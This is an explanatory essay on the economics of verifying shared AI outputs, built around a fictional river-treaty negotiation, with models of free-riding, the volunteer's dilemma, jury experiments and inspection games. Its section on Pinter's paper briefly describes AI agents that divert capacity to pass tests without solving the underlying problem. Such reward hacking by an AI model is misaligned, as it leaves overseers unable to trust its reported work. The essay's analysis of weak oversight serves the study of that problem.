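# Who Checks a Shared AI Output? Free-Riding and Opposing Interests in Collective Decisions

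## What makes checking a shared AI output a public good?

A group that makes a decision together usually works from shared documents, such as a draft text, a forecast, or a summary of what each member wants. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write some of these documents and sometimes make mistakes. Finding the mistakes takes time and money. If one member does the work and reports the result, the others get the same protection without contributing, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to do it. Economists have studied this pattern as a public goods problem since the 1950s.

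Suppose ten countries that share a river ask an AI system to draft an agreement on how to divide its water. The draft forecasts the river's flow over the next thirty years, summarizes how much water each country has drawn in the past, cites earlier treaties and court rulings, and sets a yearly allotment for each country. All ten delegations receive the same text on the same day. Any of them could hire hydrologists and lawyers to check it, but none is required to.

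The ten countries are fictional, but real practice is close to the example. *Large Language Models and International Law* lists identifying, interpreting and forming international law among the possible uses of language models (AI systems that read and write text), but warns that these uses still need empirical testing. At the 2025 talks in Geneva on a global plastics treaty, delegates from more than 160 countries could consult a free AI app that summarises and compares national positions and tracks changes in the draft treaty. The German development agency GIZ built the app and describes it in *Negotiate more effectively with AI*. A researcher interviewed in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, from the British research funding agency ARIA, says that AI agents can now negotiate, implement and enforce agreements from end to end.

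The river draft is a *shared output*, meaning one AI product on which several parties base a decision. A *check*, or verification, is the work a party does to find out whether a shared output is right. A *public good* benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they contributed to it, and *free-riding* means leaving others to contribute while sharing the benefit.

### Who gets the result

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues classify goods by two properties in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. An oil reserve is both, so it is a private good. A satellite network is excludable but not rivalrous, so it is a club good. A stable climate is neither, so it is a public good in the strict sense.

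The result of a check is never rivalrous. If country A's hydrologists discover that the draft counts a reservoir twice, nine other delegations can use that fact without using it up. Whether the result is excludable depends on what A does next. To get the text corrected, A has to tell the other delegations what is wrong. After that, none of them can be excluded from the result, so it is a pure public good.

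But A can also keep the result to itself. Suppose its experts find that the forecast overstates the flow, so that in a dry year the river cannot fill all ten allotments. Instead of announcing this, A could offer to give up part of its allotment in exchange for first call on whatever water there is. The other delegations, who still believe the forecast, would think the offer generous, but A would secure a real supply by giving up water that the river could not provide. A could also tell only two allies, which would make the result a club good.

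The chance to use the result of a check privately gives A a reason to do the check, but also a reason to hide the result.

A check that finds nothing raises a separate difficulty. Knowing that the draft is sound would be useful to all ten, but the other nine cannot see whether A looked hard, briefly or not at all. Engineers face the same problem when they design networks in which strangers' computers run AI models for pay. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a "lazy verifier" that skips the computation, posts an arbitrary verdict of acceptance and relies on other verifiers' honesty to collect its reward undetected. As a defence, the paper proposes requiring each verifier to commit in advance to results that it could hardly produce without doing the work, but a diplomat who approves a draft gives the others no such proof.

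Public goods are sometimes supplied anyway. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and incentive to supply a good, and to benefit from it, whatever the others do. A rich country at the river's mouth that draws nearly all its water from the river might well pay for a full check alone, which would also benefit the other nine countries.

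### Cheap to check is not the same as checked

AI drafts appeal to groups making joint decisions partly because recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one. Bitcoin, the digital currency, relies on an extreme case of this. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) explains that finding a qualifying hash (a string of digits, computed from data, that meets a set condition) takes a great deal of computation, while checking it takes a single step, so every participant can verify the entire ledger independently. Rival delegations would like to be able to check a treaty draft as easily, since none of them would accept a text from another country's lawyers on trust. If each delegation can test the text for itself, who or what wrote it matters much less.

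Useful work, however, is rarely both hard to do and easy to check, as *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* also notes. A formal mathematical proof is one exception. A person or machine writes it in a language so strict that a small program can check every step, and the program gives the same result to everyone who runs it. A person still has to confirm that the theorem as written is the one people wanted, but that takes far less work than finding the proof.

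The river draft contains little of this kind. Anyone can add up the ten allotments. An expert can examine the rainfall records behind the forecast and rerun the model on other assumptions, but only thirty years of actual flow will settle whether the forecast was right. The legal citations are harder to check than the sum but easier than the forecast. Confirming that a ruling exists takes minutes, but deciding whether it supports the clause that depends on it means reading the ruling and any later cases that narrowed it, and two competent lawyers may still disagree.

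Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put this difference into a formula. Their February 2026 paper models an economy in which AI agents do much of the work and people have trouble verifying it (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work across most tasks). In its simplest form, the cost of verifying task *i* is

c_H(i) = w · t_fb(i) / S_nm

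where *w* is the verifier's wage, *t_fb* the time until the world shows whether the output was right, and *S_nm* the verifier's stock of experience. For a machine-checked proof the delay is close to zero, and so is the cost. For corporate strategy or economic policy it runs to years, and Catalini and colleagues conclude that most such work is too expensive to verify at all. An expert who vouches for it charges for carrying responsibility over those years as well as for the hours of reading. The flow forecast clearly belongs with these slow cases.

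In the model, people can safely leave a task to AI when the AI does it for less than a human wage and the cost of checking, c_H, is below *B*, the amount that whoever deploys the AI will spend on verification. A low c_H is therefore not enough if *B* is lower still. *B* depends on what a failure would cost the deployer, so it falls sharply where the harm is diffuse or the penalty weak. Sharing an output lowers *B* further. A delegation that is confident another will check a clause gains nothing from checking it too, so its *B* for that clause falls to zero and it won't spend even an afternoon on the check.

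*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes a similar problem for workers acting alone, who have no group to rely on. In its model, a worker who is moderately good at checking AI output may still pass it on untouched because they personally gain little from checking. A busy reader also can't tell from a draft's appearance where to start checking. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) argues that once polished prose, figures and citations are easy to generate, they become weaker signs that a research paper is reliable. The same presumably applies to treaty clauses.

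### The supply of checking knowledge

Catalini and colleagues also treat the knowledge and tools that checkers use as a public good. When one firm verifies its AI agents carefully, it produces precedents, software and safety knowledge that make verification cheaper for other firms. The firm bears the full cost but gets only a small part of the benefit.

Their derivation is short. Each firm chooses an effort *v*, at a cost κ(*v*) that climbs ever more steeply. The efforts of all firms add up to a total *V*, and a higher total raises *s_v*, the share of AI work that people can afford to verify. The harm to society is the part of AI work that is both unverified and out of line with what people intended: (1 − τ)(1 − *s_v*)*L_a*, where *L_a* is the amount of AI work and τ runs from 0 to 1 as the agents' behaviour comes closer to human intentions. If each firm bears only a fraction ϑ of that harm,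 it stops adding effort at the point where

κ′(v) = ϑ (1 − τ) L_a · ∂s_v/∂V

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, and the right side is the harm that effort spares the firm. A planner who cared about everyone would set ϑ to 1. Because the cost curve steepens, any smaller ϑ means less effort, and verification approaches zero as ϑ does. If the cost is a simple quadratic and each unit of effort has the same effect, a firm that bears a tenth of the harm makes a tenth of the effort the planner would choose.

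The equation predicts more checking than its own assumptions imply. Catalini and colleagues assume a continuum of firms, each too small to affect the total, and taken literally, this means a selfish firm would make no effort even at ϑ = 1. It is probably best to read the result as giving the direction of the effect (the less of the harm a firm bears, the less it checks) and not its size. This part of the paper contains no data on how much anyone checks, and they present it as a sketch, promising a full treatment later.

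They also argue that the most valuable material for checkers is a library of rare failures, edge cases and recorded outcomes. If this is left to the market, each firm keeps its library as a "proprietary moat", and other firms repeat errors that somebody has already discovered. For example, a consultancy that once caught an AI draft counting reservoirs twice can profit by selling that knowledge to its next client, and has no incentive to publish it for delegations on other rivers.

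Free-riding is in one respect a worse problem for the ten countries than for the firms in the model. A firm's effort helps its neighbours a little, through spillovers, whereas a full and published check of the river draft protects all ten countries completely. But the model assumes that the firms are identical and that none gains from another's loss. Countries on the river do gain from each other's losses, so the model can't be used to predict what they will do.

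### Whom the builders expect to check

People who design AI tools for negotiation and deliberation most often leave the checking to users. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* discusses the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements of common ground from a group's written opinions. The essay treats these statements as proposals, which participants may criticise, refine, approve or reject. That seems workable for the groups of up to five people in the original experiments. But the essay concedes that with 1,000 opinions behind a statement, it is already hard to tell whether the system has invented some of them.

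As a remedy, the essay suggests working in layers. A thousand residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system drafts a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and then one for the whole group. Participants can inspect the statements at every level. Each person has an obvious stake in their own table's statement, but nobody in particular has a stake in how the clusters are merged. The essay also mentions a more speculative use, in which states negotiate the text of international rules, and it leaves open who should train and run such a system.

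*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, is more specific. It describes several tools that nobody has yet fully built. In AI facilitation, group members approve a summary or complain about it. In automated negotiation, a trusted third party runs the neutral mediating system, but cryptography and open code replace that party when the stakes are higher. In automated arbitration, the parties confirm the system's interpretation of their contract before going ahead, and sample audits keep the system trustworthy. A party that disputes a judgement can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for human auditors.

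In the river case, open code and a trusted operator would let the delegations confirm that the promised system produced the draft, but not that its forecast is accurate. Under paid review, the delegation that has doubts pays the fee, and the other nine get any correction for free.

Some builders do specify who checks the output. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) tested an AI system that interviews one party to a dispute before the talks begin and writes a report on that party's interests. The report goes to a human mediator, and the design assumes that the mediator will provide oversight. A second AI module reviews each message before the party sees it, but mainly for conversational problems such as repetition, flattery, or accepting vague answers.

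Tools already in diplomatic use come with less provision for checking. *Small delegations, big impact*, an announcement by the German development ministry (BMZ), describes a free AI tool for climate negotiators that identifies countries' "red lines" and compares their positions. It invites feedback from users but doesn't name anyone responsible for checking the answers. GIZ points out that countries of the Global South often send only two people to such talks, to do reading that occupies dozens in other delegations. These countries need the tool because they have so few people there, which also makes them the least able to check its answers.

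### Police or bystanders

There are two opposite views of what ten delegations will do with their draft, and both are respectable.

On one view, opponents will check the output because their interests conflict. Ten parties with competing claims read the same text, each with its own experts looking for any clause that reduces its share of the water. A country that loses water through an error can win it back by finding the error, so the reward for checking is large and private. This requires neither goodwill nor an agreement about who checks what. Water that the draft gives to one country might have gone to another, so every allotment has an interested reader. Many courts rely on the same logic in adversarial procedure, where opposing parties gather and contest the evidence and a neutral judge decides.

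The other view is that everyone will assume that someone else has checked. Delegation A knows that nine rivals have the same text, and that several of them are richer and better staffed. It assumes that one of them would have objected by now if something were wrong, and since none has, it signs. The other nine sign for the same reason. If this view is right, opposing interests do not help and may even do harm, because relying on rivals seems safer when they appear more vigilant.

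Both views could be true of the same draft, because its errors do not all hurt the same people. A *one-sided error* harms one party and benefits its opponent. Suppose the AI system misreads a table and records an upstream country's past use as three cubic kilometres a year instead of five. That country is then allotted less water, and its downstream neighbour gets the difference.

A *common error* harms all the deciding parties alike. The forecast may rest on an unusually wet run of years, so that the ten allotments add up to more water than the river normally carries. All ten countries then build farms, dams and cities on water that will not come. (If one of them finds out and keeps it secret, as country A did above, the harm is no longer equal.)

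An *outsider error* harms people who take no part in the decision. The draft might set the minimum flow at the river's mouth too low, so that seawater flows into the delta and ruins a fishery there. The fishers live in an eleventh country, which has no seat at the talks.

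## How much will parties with the same interests check?

All ten delegations want a common error caught, such as a forecast that rests on unusually wet years, but they may still fail to check for it. Economists study such cases with the *volunteer's dilemma*, a game in which one contribution is enough to supply a public good and each player would rather someone else made it.

### The basic model

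Suppose *n* parties share an output that contains an error with probability *p*. If the error stands, each party loses *L*. Any party can check at cost *c*, and a check always finds the error, which the group then corrects. Each party decides whether to check without knowing what the others will do.

A party on its own compares *c* with *pL*, the loss it can expect if it does nothing, and checks when *c* is smaller. In a group, a check helps the party that pays for it only when nobody else checks. If all of them check, each could save *c* by stopping, and if none does, each could gain by starting. When all behave alike, the only stable outcome is therefore that each checks with some probability *q*, at which checking and not checking cost it the same. (Nobody has to toss a coin. It is enough that each party is this unsure about the others.)

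The other *n* − 1 parties all fail to check with probability (1 − q)^(n−1), so a party that does not check expects to lose *pL* times that amount. Setting this loss equal to *c* gives

(1 − q)^(n−1) = c / (pL)

and the chance that nobody at all checks is

(1 − q)^n = (c / (pL))^(n/(n−1))

Let *p* be 0.05, *L* 1,000 and *c* 10, with *L* and *c* in the same unit of money. A lone party always checks, because it pays 10 to avoid an expected loss of 50. With two parties, each checks 80% of the time, and nobody checks 4% of the time. With ten, each checks only 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody checks is about 17%. As the group grows, this chance rises toward a limit of 20%.

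The average number of checks is about 1.6 for any group of two or more, but their distribution changes with group size. In a large group, several parties sometimes do the same check, and at other times no one does it.

Each party is indifferent between checking and not checking, so its expected loss is 10, the same as if it checked. Ten parties together therefore expect to lose 100, about 16 from checking and 84 from errors that nobody finds, whereas they would lose 10 in total if exactly one of them checked.

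### What happens when the AI improves

If a better AI cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.5%, each party's expected loss is only 5. A check costs 10, so none of them checks. Yet ten parties together have an expected loss of 50, five times the cost of the check that would prevent it.

| Parties | Undetected harm, 5% error rate | Total cost, 5% error rate | Undetected harm and total cost, 0.5% error rate |
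|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 84 | 100 | 50 |
| 100 | 984 | 1,000 | 500 |

The ten parties are better off with the better AI, since their total cost falls by half. Errors become ten times rarer, but the harm from undetected errors falls by only 40%, because the parties stop checking. With two parties, that harm rises from 4 to 10, but they are still better off because they no longer spend 16 on checks.

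In this example, a party stops checking once the error rate drops below *c*/*L*, or 1%. For the ten parties as a group, checking is worthwhile until the rate drops below a tenth of that, or 0.1%. Between 0.1% and 1%, the group would benefit from a check that no single party has reason to make. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), which models readers who can ignore, trust or verify a paper written with AI, finds the same cutoff for a reader acting alone. Verifying beats trusting only if the paper's reliability is at most 1 − *c*/*L*, or 99% in this example.

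Above the cutoff, making the AI more reliable can increase the chance that an error both occurs and survives. This chance is *p* times the chance that nobody checks. As the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the chance of a surviving error rises from 0.84% to 1% for ten parties, and from 0.2% to 1% for two, a fivefold increase. In a very large group it stays at about 1%, because the chance that nobody checks rises by the same factor as the error rate falls.

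*Counting the Bandages* (2026) derives a similar result for a single worker who decides how long to spend checking an AI's output. When the AI improves, workers who judge its error rate correctly and still find some checking worthwhile cut their checking time just enough that as many errors get through as before. The paper also predicts that workers who trust the AI too much finish faster but produce worse work.

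Misplaced trust does even more harm in a group. If the ten parties believe the error rate is 0.5% when it is really 5%, none of them checks and they lose 500 on average, compared with 100 if they had known the true rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) also cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as the AI they supervise becomes more accurate.

### When everybody knows who will check

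So far the parties have all behaved alike, but the same model has another equilibrium in which one known party always checks and the others never do. At the 5% error rate, the checker keeps checking because stopping would save it 10 but lead to an expected loss of 50. The others don't check because a second check would find nothing new. The total cost is 10 instead of 100.

The checker is no worse off than before, because its expected cost was already 10, and the other nine pay nothing. But each party would prefer to be one of the nine. The model has ten equilibria of this kind, one for each possible checker, and doesn't determine which will occur, so naming the checker in advance may help. At the 0.5% error rate, none of these equilibria exist, because even a party that knows it is the only possible checker will not pay 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5. Unequal stakes can restore one. If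 the country at the river's mouth would lose 5,000, its expected loss is 25, so it will pay 10 to check.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, holds that if each juror is independently more likely to be right than wrong, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote. In *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* (2003), Kaushik Mukhopadhaya argued that larger juries can be less accurate. Following a trial takes effort, and what one attentive juror learns benefits the whole jury, so members of a larger jury pay less attention. Mukhopadhaya used this argument against American judges who held that juries of six are inferior to juries of twelve.

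Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, replied that the result depends on particular assumptions. In their numerical example, an attentive juror reads the evidence correctly 75% of the time, and the burden of being attentive equals a tenth of the value of a right verdict. Mukhopadhaya had assigned a value of zero to a jury with no attentive jurors, as if its verdict were always wrong. Under that assumption, accuracy in the example is highest with three jurors.

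However, a jury that has heard nothing can still guess and be right half the time. When Bag and colleagues account for this, accuracy is highest with one juror, who always pays attention and is right 75% of the time. With two jurors, each pays attention 60% of the time and the verdict is right 71% of the time. Three jurors who all paid attention would be right 84% of the time, but in equilibrium they do no better than two. These comparisons, like Mukhopadhaya's, consider only accuracy. When Bag and colleagues also subtract the effort of paying attention, a single juror does best whichever value they give to an inattentive jury.

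Both corrections strengthen the case for small juries. But the case weakens without Mukhopadhaya's further assumption that all jurors behave alike. Bag and colleagues show that in other equilibria, a few jurors sometimes pay attention and the rest never do. A jury of twelve in which three sometimes pay attention is exactly as accurate as a jury of three, so the other nine do no harm. None of these equilibria is better for every juror than the others, so the theory gives no reason to expect one in particular.

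The same is true of the river draft. If eight of the ten delegations reliably leave the checking to the other two, the chance that nobody checks is 4%, the same as with two parties, rather than 17%. A large group does worse than a small one only when its members are unsure who is supposed to check.

Whether the members share what they find also matters. In Mukhopadhaya's model jurors deliberate, so one attentive juror is enough if attentive jurors are always right. *Secret ballots and costly information gathering* (Guha, 2016) considers jurors who vote in secret without talking, as they do in Brazil. Suppose again that attention costs a tenth of the value of a right verdict, but now always reveals the truth. With three silent jurors, each is attentive 77% of the time and the group reaches the right verdict 96% of the time. With fifteen, the figures are 8% and 62%. Fifteen jurors who pooled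 what they learned would be right about 91% of the time under the same assumptions. Publishing the result of a check makes free-riding possible, but in a large group it does far more good than harm.

Guha also reports a finding by Koriyama and Szentes (2009) that committees larger than the ideal size do only slightly worse. Similarly, in the basic model, the chance that nobody checks hardly rises between ten parties and a hundred. But the total harm from a missed error rises much more, because every party suffers from it.

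### What people did in the laboratory

All of these results assume that people calculate. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim tested this in *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015), with 406 students at the University of Pittsburgh in 37 sessions of 25 rounds each. In each round a computer sorted the students into groups of three, seven or thirteen and assigned each group a red or a blue jar without revealing which. Students could pay to draw one ball from their group's jar. In some sessions 70% of the balls had the jar's colour, and in others all of them did.

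Everyone then voted on the colour, and each member earned 100 points, worth a dollar, if the majority was right. A draw cost 5, 8 or 25 points, except in five sessions where it was free. After each round in which draws cost points, the students learned how many members of their group had paid for one.

| Accuracy and cost of a draw | Group size | Members who should pay, in theory | Members who paid | Right decisions, in theory | Right decisions |
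|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 5 points | 3 | 100% | 70% | 78% | 69% |
| 70%, 5 points | 7 | 67% | 77% | 77% | 82% |
| 70%, 8 points | 3 | 100% | 58% | 78% | 65% |
| 70%, 8 points | 7 | 0% | 51% | 50% | 71% |
| 70%, 8 points | 13 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 76% |
| 70%, 25 points | 3 | 0% | 27% | 50% | 56% |
| 100%, 8 points | 3 | 83% | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| 100%, 8 points | 7 | 45% | 56% | 90% | 95% |

When draws were unreliable, free-riding was much weaker than the theory predicts. At a price of 8 points, nobody in a group of seven or thirteen should have paid, but about half did, and larger groups made better decisions instead of worse ones. Diligence alone doesn't explain this, because only 58% of students paid in groups of three, where everyone should have. Students did respond to group size, but much less than the theory predicts.

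When a draw revealed the answer with certainty, behaviour came close to the prediction. The share of students who paid fell from 82% in groups of three to 56% in groups of seven, and decisions became slightly less accurate. This version of the experiment is closest to the basic model, in which a check always finds the error, so the experiment is weaker evidence against free-riding than its overall result suggests. Even this version differs from the river case, because the students could not tell one another what they had drawn.

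Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that many students may have ignored the rest of their group. A person deciding alone should pay up to 20 points for an unreliable draw, and at a price of 8 points, 28% to 42% of the students, depending on group size, bought one in all 25 rounds. But ignoring the group cannot explain why groups of three bought too little. A model in which people make random mistakes, more often when a mistake loses them few points, fits both patterns better. Experience did not help much, since students bought almost as often in the last twelve rounds as in the first thirteen.

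Similarly, Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, notes that experiments on the volunteer's dilemma usually confirm the prediction that each person contributes less in a larger group, but not the prediction that the chance of anyone contributing falls. Ginzburg attributes this to the assumption that people either contribute or don't. If people instead choose how hard to search, and more effort makes success more likely, a larger group can do better or worse depending on the fact they are looking for.

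In Ginzburg's model, voters search for a fact, and whoever finds it tells everyone they are connected to. In a larger network, each voter searches less but has more people to learn from. If the fact is easy, so that a searcher tends to find it early or not at all, the extra people more than make up for the lost effort. But they don't make up for it when the fact is hard and can only be found after long work. Ten delegations should therefore be more likely than two to notice that the allotments add up wrongly, but less likely to discover that the forecast is based on wet years.

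### Models in which each party checks its own AI

Four other models deal with AI directly, but none of them has several parties checking one shared output. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a single worker, who either does a task by hand, passes on the AI's answer unchecked, or passes it on after checking. The worker weighs the expected gain from checking against the effort, and that gain falls in proportion to the AI's error rate, as *pL* does in the basic model. The institution that employs the worker has more to lose from a failure than the worker does.

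In one numerical example, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, which bears only 30% of the worker's effort cost. If checking is not worthwhile for the worker, they hand the task to the AI whenever the effort cost of doing it by hand exceeds 1.4. The institution would want this only if the effort cost exceeded about 8.7, and in the example it never exceeds 5.

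A slight change in the worker's skill or the AI's quality can also move the worker abruptly from doing the task by hand to not checking the AI's output at all. A better AI leads more workers to switch, so the quality of some workers' output falls. Workers check too little here because they bear too little of the loss, not because they free-ride.

The paper also fits its equations to data on a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The fit implies that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors while spending most of the time on checking. This is an illustration based on one person, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a check always finds the error. If a check in the river example found only 9% of errors, it would save a party 4.5 on average and cost 10, so no party would check, even at the 5% error rate.

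The supplier of the AI might check the output instead. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models firms that buy answers from AI models and can verify them before reselling them. Buyers cannot see how much a seller verifies, but they leave after a false answer. Sellers verify because they fear losing future business, and they verify more when more of their customers have a lot to lose. In a one-off sale, they do not verify at all. A river treaty is close to a one-off sale, since countries may renegotiate it only once in a generation.

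By contrast, Pinter (2026) finds in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* that owners of firms using AI agents do not necessarily buy too little verification, and may even buy too much. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models agents that may divert computing capacity from useful work to a task that earns them a good score, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Verification makes this diversion less rewarding for the agent.

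Owners verify too much because each takes the current wage as given when deciding how much to verify. When all owners verify more, their AI agents do more useful work, firms compete for the same workers, and wages rise. Firms then earn less from useful work, so the agents go back to diverting some capacity. The others' spending on verification therefore partly cancels the improvement each owner paid for, and people would be better off if all owners verified slightly less.

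That result holds when diversion harms only the firm where it happens. Pinter also considers the case where total diversion across all firms raises the chance of a loss that hits everyone. Verification by one firm then also protects the others, which gives each firm a reason to verify too little. This effect can be larger or smaller than the one behind the earlier result. Pinter finds a stronger case for moving money from AI capacity to verification than for adding money. If all firms move a little, diversion falls, useful output stays about the same, and people gain.

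Catalini and colleagues reach the opposite result, that firms verify too little, because they assume that each firm's effort makes verification cheaper for the rest and that each firm bears only part of the harm it causes. Their model leaves out the rise in wages that occurs in Pinter's when every firm verifies. Pinter's firms benefit from one another's verification only through the common risk. The papers therefore differ in whether one firm's checking helps the others or raises what they pay for labour.

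A correction to the river forecast helps all ten delegations and doesn't make anyone's workers more expensive. For a shared error like this, it seems safer to predict that the parties will check too little, although the results from the Pittsburgh students suggest that the shortfall may be smaller than the equations imply.

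## Do opposing interests bring errors to light?

Allies leave checking to one another because a single report protects them all. But when an error helps one party and harms another, the party that benefits has no reason to report it, so the harmed party must find the error itself or bear the loss.

Suppose two countries, A and B, share a draft, with the same numbers as in the volunteer's dilemma. The draft contains an error with probability 0.05, and a check costs 10 and always finds it. But here the error moves 1,000 from one country to the other, in either direction with equal chance. Each country therefore expects to lose 25 through errors against it and to gain 25 through errors in its favour. A country that checks pays 10 and reports only the errors against it, so it avoids the expected loss of 25. The table shows each country's average gain or loss, with A's first.

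| | B checks | B does not check |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | −10, −10 | +15, −25 |
| A does not check | −25, +15 | 0, 0 |

A can't free-ride on B, because B will stay silent about the errors that hurt A. Checking therefore leaves A 15 better off whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both check, so every error comes to light. With two allies, there was a 4% chance that neither checked.

If the error rate falls to 0.5%, each country expects to lose only 2.5 from errors against it, so neither will pay 10 to check. Opposing interests remove free-riding, but they don't stop parties from neglecting rare errors. A lone party hurt by every error stops checking when the error rate drops below 1%, but A and B stop sooner, below 2%, because each is hurt by only half of the errors.

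The incentive to check also weakens as the number of possible victims grows. If there is a 5% chance of an error that takes 1,000 from one of ten countries at random, each country expects to lose 5, which is too little to justify checking the whole draft. But a country will check the figures for its own allotment if doing so costs only 1. Rivals should therefore be better at finding errors in a table with a row for each country than in a clause that might hurt any of them.

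A and B would both be better off if they could agree not to check. An error only moves water between them, so on average they lose nothing by leaving errors alone, but two checks cost 20. Checking helps the pair only if a wrong allotment does further damage, such as drying out fields the loser has already planted.

### When one side controls the draft

So far the errors have been accidents. Suppose instead that the upstream country runs the AI system and can alter a figure before anyone else sees the draft. The change would move 1,000 from the downstream neighbour to the upstream country. The neighbour can inspect the draft for 10, and an inspection always exposes the change. The neighbour then gets its water back, and the upstream country loses 4,000 in penalties and trust. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*, and they developed it to study arms control.

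Neither side can always do the same thing. If the upstream country never cheated, its neighbour would stop inspecting, and then the upstream country would gain by cheating. If the neighbour always inspected, the upstream country would never cheat, and the inspections would waste money. In the only stable outcome, each side is unsure what the other will do.

Let *h* be the chance of cheating and *i* the chance of an inspection. The neighbour is indifferent about inspecting when the cost equals the loss it expects to prevent, and the upstream country is indifferent about cheating when the expected gain equals the expected penalty:

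h · 1,000 = 10, so h = 1%

(1 − i) · 1,000 = i · 4,000, so i = 20%

If *c* is the cost of inspecting, *L* the amount at stake and *F* the penalty, the general solution is a cheating rate of h = c/L and an inspection rate of i = L/(L + F). Both rates stay above zero as long as inspecting has a cost and undetected cheating brings a gain. In the example, 0.8% of drafts contain a change that nobody finds.

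Each side's rate depends on the other side's costs, so if the penalty doubles to 8,000, the upstream country still cheats 1% of the time. Its neighbour inspects less, about 11% of the time, so slightly more cheating goes undetected. Reducing the cost of an inspection to 1 does lower the cheating rate, to 0.1%. If the neighbour could commit in advance to inspecting just over 20% of drafts, the upstream country would never cheat. The neighbour would then lose about 2 per draft instead of 10.

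A more reliable AI can encourage cheating. At the 5% error rate, accidental errors hurt the neighbour in 2.5% of drafts. Inspecting becomes worthwhile at 1%, so the neighbour always inspects and the upstream country doesn't dare to cheat. At the 0.5% rate, accidents hurt the neighbour in only 0.25% of drafts, so the upstream country can cheat in about another 0.75% before inspecting becomes worthwhile. (This assumes that the upstream country faces no penalty for accidents.) Errors that hurt the neighbour fall from 2.5% of drafts to 1%, but most of them now go uncorrected.

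### What rivals tell a judge

A party that finds an error still has to convince whoever can correct it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied a decision maker who depends on evidence from people who have a stake in the decision and can hide evidence but can't fake it. If the decision maker is well informed and understands their motives, competition between them may be unnecessary. For example, a judge who knows that a country keeps river gauge records will assume the worst if the country doesn't produce them, but a judge who has never heard of the records can't do this. Even competition isn't generally enough in such cases, but Milgrom and Roberts find that the judge needs less knowledge and sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

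Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give the condition in its simplest form: all the facts are revealed if, whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known. One-sided errors meet this condition because each, by definition, has a victim. But the result applies to parties who already know the facts, so it doesn't establish whether a victim will make the effort to discover them.

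Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares two opponents who argue before an arbitrator with an arbitrator who investigates alone. The adversarial procedure was strictly better even when the arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the two parties. Part of the reason may be that two opponents look at the evidence twice and an investigator only once, as Gentzkow and Kamenica note. The arbitrator can also learn from missing evidence by counting its absence against the party more likely to have had it.

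Other assumptions give a less decisive result. In Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, the parties know more than the judge, but the court sees only the most favourable evidence that each side could produce. A neutral judge averages all the evidence, and neither procedure is better in every case.

None of this explains why anyone would look for evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to pay for that work, and Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate their model in a form that is easy to try with numbers. Suppose a river commission can raise an allotment, cut it or leave it unchanged. One line of inquiry may produce evidence for raising it, and another evidence for cutting it. Each costs 10 to pursue and succeeds with probability 0.4. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the allotment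 stays the same. The commission can't prove how hard anyone worked or what they found, so it can make payment depend only on its own decision.

A single investigator who earns a bonus whenever the allotment changes has a 40% chance of the bonus after one search and a 48% chance after both. The second search adds little because its result may undo the first. The bonus must be 125 to make the second search worthwhile, so the investigator earns 60 on average for work that costs 20. Once each search's chance of success reaches one half, no bonus will get both searches done.

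The commission could hire two advocates, one for each side, and pay each only if its side wins. An advocate wins 24% of the time if it searches and never if it doesn't, so a bonus of about 42 is enough to make searching worthwhile. Together, the two advocates earn 20 on average, which equals the cost of their work. Countries with opposing claims on the river already have a similar incentive, because a successful argument brings them water.

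Beniers and colleagues add that if evidence for one side emerges early, the other side is discouraged from searching further unless it also earns something for preserving the status quo. If the advocates take turns, the commission can adjust the second advocate's reward based on what the first has found. The commission then pays less, but it either waits longer to decide or gets less evidence.

### Disagreement and concealment

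An adviser with something to argue for may work harder but may also report the results selectively. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007; journal version 2009) examines this with an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision maker but holds different beliefs about the facts. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence and can then disclose or withhold what turns up.

Suppose the decision maker expects the river to carry 50 cubic kilometres a year and the adviser expects 60. The adviser finds a flow record that points to 40, and both would give it the same weight as their earlier belief. The adviser now thinks 50 is right, but the decision maker would plan for 45 if she saw the record. Without it, she will plan for roughly 50, so the adviser hides it. In general, if ρ is the weight that new evidence deserves, a fraction 1 − ρ of the original disagreement remains after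 both have seen the evidence, so only perfect evidence removes the disagreement completely.

The adviser also works harder than a like-minded one would. He expects the evidence to persuade the decision maker, and he knows that if he reports no evidence, she will suspect him of hiding something and move away from his view. Che and Kartik conclude that a slight disagreement is better than none, because it noticeably increases effort and leads to almost no concealment. They point out that both motives disappear if the decision maker lets the adviser decide.

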